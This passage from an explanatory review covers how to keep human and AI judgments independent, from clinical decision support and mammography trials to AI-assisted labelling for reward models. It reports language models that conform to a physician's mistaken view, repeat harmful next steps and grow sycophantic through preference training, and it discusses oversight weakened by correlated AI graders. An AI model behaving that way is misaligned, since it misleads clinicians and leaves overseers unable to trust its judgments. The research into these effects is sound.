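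### Does explaining the advice close the gap?

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations, across 16 experimental conditions and another 50,390 judgments. The tree did better in 11 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three.

These results are less favourable to the tree than its 11 wins suggest. In three of them, people judging hotel reviews saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer. The tree used that answer, which was right 87% of the time, so it isn't surprising that these wins were among the largest. Of the other eight, only the win with dermatologists was clearly larger than chance would explain. There, adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis didn't improve accuracy, while the tree raised it by about 3 points.

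All three losses also came from the hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time, so asking a second person to settle a disagreement was little better than tossing a coin. When people saw the AI's answer and its accuracy, they beat the tree by 6 points. If people have almost no skill at a task, telling them how good the AI is works better than asking for their independent opinion.

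### What the simulation leaves out

Real tie-breakers might not behave like the people in the recordings, who judged an ordinary mix of cases. In a working tree, they would see only disputed cases and know that someone had already disagreed with the AI. This might make them more careful or lead them to guess which answer came from the AI. The first person might also put in less effort, knowing that others will check the result.

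An organisation also has to pay for the second person, whom it needs in 20% to 49% of cases. But the tree takes less time than having several people judge every case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people on six datasets, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people.

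One reason is that people's answers tend to resemble each other's more than they resemble the AI's. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was higher between two people than between a person and the AI in five of the six datasets. The exception was rearrest prediction, where the difference was small. An AI with different weaknesses can therefore add more to a person's judgment than another person would.

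However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The companion paper's formulas for correlated judgments show how this can happen. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, with a kappa of 0.5 between two people and 0.3 between a person and the AI. The tree is then right 79.3% of the time, more often than a majority vote of three people (77.3%) but slightly less often than the AI alone. If all the judgments were independent, the tree would be clearly more accurate than both.

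Berger and colleagues argue that people must stay involved for legal and ethical reasons, and the tree ensures that at least one person supports every decision. But on these datasets, involving people made decisions less accurate than leaving them to the AI.

On other tasks, combining blind judgments can be more accurate than using the AI alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made systematically different errors. The cases also had many possible diagnoses, which may have helped because a doctor and a model that were both wrong would often have disagreed.

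### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening offers evidence from real decisions. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. The second radiologist can often see the first one's opinion.

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. For ten readers, the researchers could also compare agreement with the same partners in both roles, and for four of them it changed significantly with who read first. If second readers had always judged independently, the order shouldn't have mattered.

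The study found no link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers they detected. This is only slightly reassuring, because the 712 cancers were spread across 81 pairs, about nine per pair, and the researchers didn't count cancers that appeared between screenings. De Vries and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which second readers who couldn't see the first opinion found more cancers, and called more women back for further tests, than those who could.

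Radiologists may respond differently when the first reader is an AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists more than half the time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that either an AI or another radiologist had drawn around suspicious areas. In a random half of the cases, they knew whether the AI or the radiologist had drawn them.

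Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when an AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI was the weaker first reader because it raised more false alarms. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI's reading as after a radiologist's. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

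This scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. In another 32 readings, both the first and second readers missed the cancer. The high share of cancers probably made the radiologists unusually alert, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for ordinary screening. But the pattern resembles the one in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people resisted wrong advice fairly well but also resisted correct advice.

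### AI marks compared with a separate AI reading

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that didn't keep the radiologists' judgments independent of the AI's. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

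| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The drop in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. But Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) designed this part of the trial to test whether AI support was no worse than double reading, and AI support passed that test (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*).

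MASAI shows that radiologists who see an AI's marks can do better than two radiologists without AI. It can't show whether they would have done even better without seeing the marks, because no group used the same AI with its marks hidden. The AI also determined which women got a second human reader, so some of the benefit may come from using the radiologists' time well.

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read each examination separately, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI alone detected 2% fewer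 than the two radiologists, a difference that could easily be chance.

A separate AI reading may be useful because AI and radiologists miss somewhat different cancers. Sossavi and colleagues found that radiologists were especially likely to miss subtle differences between the breasts, while seven of the eight cancers that the AI missed were masses. They also describe a study by van Winkel and colleagues in which AI tended to overlook very small lesions without calcium deposits, while radiologists more often missed larger lesions with calcium deposits.

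MASAI combined AI marks with a new way of assigning readers, while the ScreenTrustCAD figure comes from replacing one radiologist. MASAI's 29% increase in detection therefore doesn't mean that showing the AI's marks works better than hiding them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across these trials and a Korean one, but advises readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

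Larger tests of separate AI readings are under way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which Google's AI replaced the second reader for 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to adjust its threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that will test such a replacement in practice.

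Whether keeping judgments independent reduces shared errors depends partly on how people settle disagreements. According to Sossavi and colleagues, replacing a radiologist with AI in ScreenTrustCAD increased the number of cases that needed discussion by 38%. The AI had read each mammogram independently, but the radiologists who made the final decision in those discussions gave its flags less weight than flags from other radiologists.

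## Ways of arranging the exchange so that advice stays informative

An independent judgment helps only if the people who receive it use it well. Hospitals and companies can change when a person answers, what information the model gets about that person's view, what the advice contains, and how many advisors give it. Most of these changes limit either the model's influence on the person or the person's influence on the model, but not both, and a few increase influence.

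### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think again. Examples include the checklists that pilots and doctors use, and a doctor's deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation could strengthen that impression even if nobody checks it.

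In one experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. One group worked without AI, and two saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Of the other three groups, one had to answer before seeing the advice, one had to wait 30 seconds for it, and one had to click a button to request it. Among the groups offered AI advice, only the one that answered first left a record of what each person thought before seeing it. People who had to wait could have spent the 30 seconds thinking about something else.

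Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with immediate explanations, but people still sometimes followed wrong advice when they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a hospital that let its staff choose an interface might end up with the least protective one. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that interrupting people too much can make them perform worse.

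The benefit doesn't appear in every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. Answering first also made little difference to lay people's average accuracy in the dermatology experiments.

One objection to these designs is that committing to an answer makes people more resistant to good advice as well as bad. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, so they let one group choose whether to see the advice. The physicians who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial may have become resistant in this way, though the model's advice to them was also less independent.

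Whether stubbornness does harm depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. Consider only cases where a doctor working alone would disagree with the model and one of them is right. Suppose doctors who see the advice first accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while doctors who commit to their own answer first accept 50% and 25%. If the model is right in half of these cases, committing first raises the doctors' accuracy from 60% to 62.5%. If it is right in two thirds of them, committing first lowers their accuracy from 63% to 58%. With these numbers, committing first helps only if the model is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements.

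Recording a doctor's first answer lets the hospital find out how often its doctors and its model are each right, even when it doesn't improve the decision. Doctors might defend that answer less if they recorded a probability instead of a verdict, or if colleagues couldn't see it.

### Keeping the person's view away from the model

The simplest way to keep the model blind to the user's opinion is to describe the case in a fresh conversation and leave that opinion out. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily, and suggest that clinicians get the model's list of diagnoses before entering their own. The doctor can still write down an answer elsewhere before reading the list. Either can finish first, as long as neither has seen the other's answer.

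Starting a fresh conversation would have prevented GPT-4o's 30-point loss on diagnoses that the physician had missed, but would have made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro. It takes little effort, but the doctor has to describe the case neutrally. Asking "Could this cough be pneumonia?" reveals the doctor's suspicion, and describing only the symptoms that fit it might too. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the doctor's opinion could also carry over into the new one.

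Clinicians may not naturally ask for independent advice. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through written cases. In ordinary chats, the clinicians typed simple prompts, scanned the reply for a detail that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the model played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. But such a note often includes the doctor's own assessment, which the doctor would have to remove to keep it from influencing the model's advice.

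### Telling the model to doubt the person

If the model has already seen a physician's opinion, the physician can still reduce that opinion's influence by admitting doubt. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, the physician's list began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". In another, the model's instructions described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and a third version did both.

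When the physician's list lacked the right diagnosis, GPT-5 included it in 65.1% of runs, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. All three versions closed this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis in 67.3% of runs with the misleading list, 73.0% when the physician also expressed doubt, and 70.5% when it worked alone. The models still benefited from good lists, but the changes did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the right diagnosis first after a misleading list.

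They also reduced how often the models repeated harmful next steps from the physician's input. The table gives averages for the three models, with 20 runs per case.

| Possible harm to the patient | Steps repeated in at least one run, before and after | Steps repeated in more than half of runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 23.2% → 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 24.2% → 1.2% |
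| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 7.7% → 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 3.7% → 2.9% |

Expressing doubt helped least with the most dangerous steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal ones at least once under the ordinary prompt, and between 37.0% and 51.9% under the three new versions. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such steps, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new versions reliably protect against these errors.

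Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and should pass that flag to the model. This would help doctors who suspect they are wrong, but a doctor who is confidently wrong needs the model's independent judgment more and would not flag any uncertainty. The hospital could instead add a statement of doubt to every request. The statement would often be untrue, but in these tests the models that received it kept most of what they gained from experts.

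### Asking many times and keeping the majority

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Lopez and colleagues also tried keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. Across all 21 model configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of moderately harmful ones fell from 54.6% to 23.0%. With this filter, ten configurations repeated none of the potentially fatal steps, but GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of them and LLaMA 3.3 70B repeated 33.3%.

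Someone who normally asks once would gain less than these reductions suggest, because the starting figures count any step that appeared in even one of the 20 runs. The filter can also make a consistent mistake more likely to reach the user. A harmful step that appears in 80% of a model's single answers would appear in more than 99% of its filtered answers, although the filter almost always removes a step that appears in only 20%.

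The filter also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps and kept 73.1%. The expert had supplied these steps, so a physician would still know about them if the filter removed them from the model's answer. Losing a useful test that the physician hadn't considered would be worse. The filter would usually remove such a test if the model suggested it in 40% of runs, and the researchers didn't measure this loss.

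All 20 runs included the same physician's opinion, so their majority answer does not combine independent judgments. Sampling would make more sense with a prompt that omits the opinion, though it would still require 20 times as much computing as a single run.

### Evidence, explanations and persuasion

The case for giving people evidence instead of a verdict is that they can check the evidence themselves. A doctor can look at an X-ray to check a model's claim that there is a shadow on the left lung, but can't check "pneumonia, 80%" in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

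Evidence helps only if people can check it easily. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. In another experiment it describes, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw complete solutions. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians could inspect and criticise a model's reasoning more easily in a visual display than in a chat, but didn't measure whether this improved diagnoses.

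Explanations that argue for a verdict have worked less well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either students' results or people's incomes. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three quarters also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off, but it slowed decisions. About 30% of people who saw only predictions did better than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive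 explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants learned the right answer after every case, so they had the chance to notice that a good argument didn't mean a good prediction. Written reasons had a similar effect on lay people in the skin experiment. A hospital that wants explanations to expose errors could instruct the model to state the strongest evidence against its answer as well as the evidence for it, but these experiments didn't test that.

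### Splitting advice by source

A model that examines both photographs and written data usually combines them into one answer, which hides any conflict between them. Mishra and colleagues tested whether also showing people a separate verdict from each source helps them catch mistakes. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

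| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: people followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: people overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed: people followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: people overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People trusted the verdict more when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing them disagree had no effect. Showing sources that agreed raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was usually right. If people had changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, their decisions would have been worse.

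The same model made both assessments and saw the asking price each time, so both could easily contain the same mistake. Participants may still have had sensible reasons for trusting the agreement, because in everyday life a conclusion is more likely to be right when two sources support it, and nobody had told them that this case was different.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. That way, the system wouldn't present agreement as reassurance. But if people know that the system always shows conflicts, they may take the absence of one as confirmation.

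### Letting the model stay silent

A model can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of cases and 50% of the time on the rest, or 80% overall. If it gives no advice on the rest, the advice people receive is right 90% of the time. People also judge the remaining cases without seeing the model's answer. This works only if the model can identify the cases where it is unreliable, and people may find those cases hard too.

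*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's withholding advice affects people's response to its later advice. The 455 participants made eight financial decisions, answering each time before they saw the AI's response. One group received advice on every decision. The other received the message "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

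Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted the final advice if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 5.3 points lower if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The apparent gain among self-rated experts came mostly from preventing a decline, since those who always received advice became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on when their first answers were wrong.

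The researchers think that evaluating constant advice tires confident people. These participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent, but in the researchers' analysis the reduced effort accounted for only about a 2.3-point increase in acceptance. How skilled people thought they were predicted their response to the silences, but their actual accuracy before advice did not.

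The experiment doesn't show that abstaining when unsure makes people better at judging advice. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they withheld its advice at random. All the advice was also sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. A system that claimed to be selective but withheld advice at random could gain the same unearned trust.

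### Adding more AI advisors

People can also consult several models to try to catch mistakes that any one of them makes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with 348 people who predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. In the main experiment, 260 people answered each question alone, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again. The advisors were simple statistical programs, each right on exactly 70% of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote out the reasons for their predictions.

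Accuracy was higher with three advisors than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of about 68% and 64%), but not significantly higher on the reoffending task. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task. The results for panels of three show that participants responded strongly when all the advisors agreed.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous, split panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous, split panel |
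|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%, 46% | 21%, 60% |
| Reoffending | 54%, 31% | 42%, 75% |
| Dating | 59%, 37% | 32%, 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to conformity pressure and describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance. But unanimity is also evidence. If each advisor is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 7/3, so

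odds that the majority is right = (7/3)^(votes for − votes against)

If the programs make mistakes independently, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 70%. People were right about 64% of the time on their own, so they had good reason to follow a unanimous panel. But the programs were all trained on the same 500 cases and probably shared some mistakes, so a unanimous vote deserved less trust than the 93% figure suggests.

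The formula also implies that a 3–2 vote among five advisors is no more informative than one advisor's opinion, and people's accuracy didn't improve after seeing such a split. Their confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks, which seems appropriate. A 4–1 vote is still right 93% of the time if the advisors' errors are unrelated. Yet with a single dissenter, people switched to the majority less often, with the rate falling from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. Dissent that weakens conformity can therefore also make people reject a majority they should follow.

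Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy an AI many times and use the artificial majority to steer people. In a further experiment, giving the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on reliance or accuracy.

### One case from start to finish

A hospital could combine several of these designs so that the doctor and the model each make a first assessment without seeing the other's, but still learn from each other. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and pain when breathing in. The doctor must decide whether to order a scan for a blood clot in the lung, and the hospital scans anyone whose risk is above 10%.

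**The doctor and the model judge separately.** The doctor examines the patient, concludes that the patient probably has pneumonia, and records a 5% risk of a clot without seeing the model's estimate. In a separate conversation, the model receives the patient's notes without the doctor's opinion and estimates the risk at 30%.

**The software locks both answers.** Neither the doctor nor the model can now change its first estimate, though both can add a later one.

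The software shows that the doctor would not order a scan but the model would. When they agree, the hospital could still send a random sample of those cases to a second doctor to look for shared mistakes.

**They exchange reasons.** The model points to a nurse's note that the patient's left calf is swollen. The doctor, who had overlooked the note, checks the leg and finds the swelling. If such swelling is four times as common in patients with a clot as in similar patients without one, the doctor's estimate of the odds of a clot rises from 5:95 to 20:95. That is a risk of 17%, so the doctor orders the scan.

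A doctor who has already raised an estimate because of a swollen calf shouldn't raise it again simply because the model's estimate was 30%. That figure already reflected the swollen calf, so the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice. If the model's estimate was also based on other reasons, the doctor should ask for them and check them separately.

The model also receives the doctor's reasons, including the sounds of infection in one lung, and lowers its estimate to 20%. The two estimates are now close, but the doctor should not treat their agreement as confirmation, because the doctor and the model have influenced each other. If they still disagreed about the scan, a second doctor who had seen neither answer could decide, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

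**The hospital keeps the first answers.** It records that the doctor began at 5% and the model at 30%, and what changed the doctor's mind. Without this record, the final estimates of 17% and 20% would make it look as if they had agreed all along. After several hundred cases, the hospital could work out how often doctors and the model are each right alone, how often they make the same mistakes, and whether doctors change their minds at the right times. To do this fairly, it would also have to find out what happened to patients who didn't have a scan.

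None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. Following it would take extra time, which a doctor in an emergency may not have. Doctors who work with the same model for months may also pick up its tendencies, even if they always answer first.

| Design | Influence it aims to limit | Main result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting advice | Model on person | Less overreliance with 199 people, but similar designs failed with 373 | People dislike it, and commitment may make them stubborn |
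| Fresh conversation without the person's view | Person on model | Avoids losses of up to 30 points when the physician has missed the diagnosis | The person must describe the case neutrally |
| Stating uncertainty | Person on model | Three models recovered the diagnoses they had lost | Little protection against potentially fatal steps |
| Keeping the majority of 20 answers | Person on model | Potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3% | Discards 20.5% of helpful steps and keeps consistent mistakes |
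| Explaining the verdict | Model on person | More reliance on right and wrong predictions, with no gain in accuracy | Persuasive explanations can slow decisions |
| Splitting advice by source | Model on person | People overruled fewer errors when the sources agreed | Agreement looks like independent confirmation |
| Staying silent on some cases | Model on person | Self-rated experts accepted 15 points more of the later advice | The silences were random, so the extra trust was unearned |
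| Several AI advisors | Any single model on person | Three beat one on two of three tasks, and five did not | Unanimous errors are hard to resist |
| Blind answers, then an exchange of reasons | Both | No test of the full sequence | Takes time and careful records |

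## Independent judgment when people and models grade AI systems

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, which is one possible cause of sycophancy. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use human ratings to test finished models.

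Raters increasingly see a model's suggestion before they choose. If the suggestion pulls their choice towards it, the label partly records the model's answer, and the model or its successor learns that answer when trained on the label.

Even labels that developers call human may involve a model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million pairs of answers to train reward models. Their annotators could consult leading language models but not rely on them fully, and the researchers still counted the result as human annotation. Other language models then labelled more pairs, using the human-labelled ones as examples. A model's suggestion that swayed one annotator could therefore affect many labels that no person checked.

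### What suggestions do to labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested with 410 online workers whether seeing an AI's labels changes the labels people choose. Most of them labelled excerpts from a set of 200, taken from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. They chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no AI labels, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

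A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions, and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but much of the agreement here came from showing everyone the same suggestions.

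GPT-4's suggestions could also change what a researcher concludes about the conversations. People working alone found speakers "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's labels as plain text found this in 19. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, partly because they also had to rate them.

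This means the assisted labels were no longer a fair test of GPT-4, but it doesn't show that the labels got worse. The task was subjective, people working alone often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes they missed.

### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against labels from people working alone. Each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions, although its answers were the same.

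This inflation can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose raters working alone answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, model A answers 70% correctly and model B 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Raters who see A's suggestions copy them on a random half of the questions.

| | True accuracy | Score against blind labels | Score against labels assisted by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 62% | 81% |
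| Model B | 80% | 68% | 65% |

Taking suggestions from a third model would help only if its answers differed enough from those of A and B. In the experiment, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against human labels. Labels that Llama had influenced would therefore probably still favour GPT-4 somewhat.

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem either, because they all see the same suggestion. In the example, a majority of five blind raters is right 94% of the time and corrects 94% of A's mistakes. If each rater instead copies A half the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time and corrects 32% of A's mistakes.

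### Which errors reviewers catch

Some errors are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted errors like those that language models make. People caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

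No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because of them. The hard tables also led people to reject correct suggestions. When only someone with specialist knowledge could tell that a suggestion was right, just 21% of people accepted it.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants did, but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

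Beck and colleagues cite earlier research by Fort and Sagot, which found that people make more systematic errors when they review suggestions and more random ones when they label alone. Random errors partly cancel out over many training examples, while a model can learn a systematic one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if the same working conditions shift many raters' choices, the reward model can learn that shift as if it were a preference. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that it happened to any particular model.

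### Sending uncertain cases to people

Developers can avoid this pull by having people and models rate separately and then choosing whose rating to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Careful human checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that matched that final rating. People rated the sentences for which this confidence was 62% or lower.

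| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People rated only 280 sentences under this rule, or 15% of the total. Their majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which explains the overall gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

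Routing can't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, including 111 of the 280 that went to people. The other 125 mistakes, more than half, would have gone straight into the dataset. To find such mistakes, a developer could have experts rate a random sample of the sentences the AI rated confidently, without showing them the AI's ratings.

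### Showing evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. The most useful was showing them the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

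When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences where the AI was right, but fell significantly where it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than people without help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Showing people two opposing AI arguments avoided overreliance but didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because they had so much to read.

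Evidence probably worked better because the AI's verdict on these sentences was wrong about 40% of the time, while its searches could still turn up a useful page. But if those searches miss the one page that refutes a sentence, a rater who reads only the evidence the AI found may make the same mistake as the AI.

Practice may account for part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided ratings came from the first round. In a later round, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that a developer tested on beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

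### Why several AI graders may count as little more than one

Developers also replace human raters with several models and keep the labels that most of the models agree on. This removes the risk that suggestions will sway a human rater, but it works well only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This excludes questions that both get right, where two accurate models would agree anyway. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from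 the same developer, and between more accurate models even when they came from different developers.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Many models will choose a wrong option that looks right, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how sure each model is. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

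CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has m options, then

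expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

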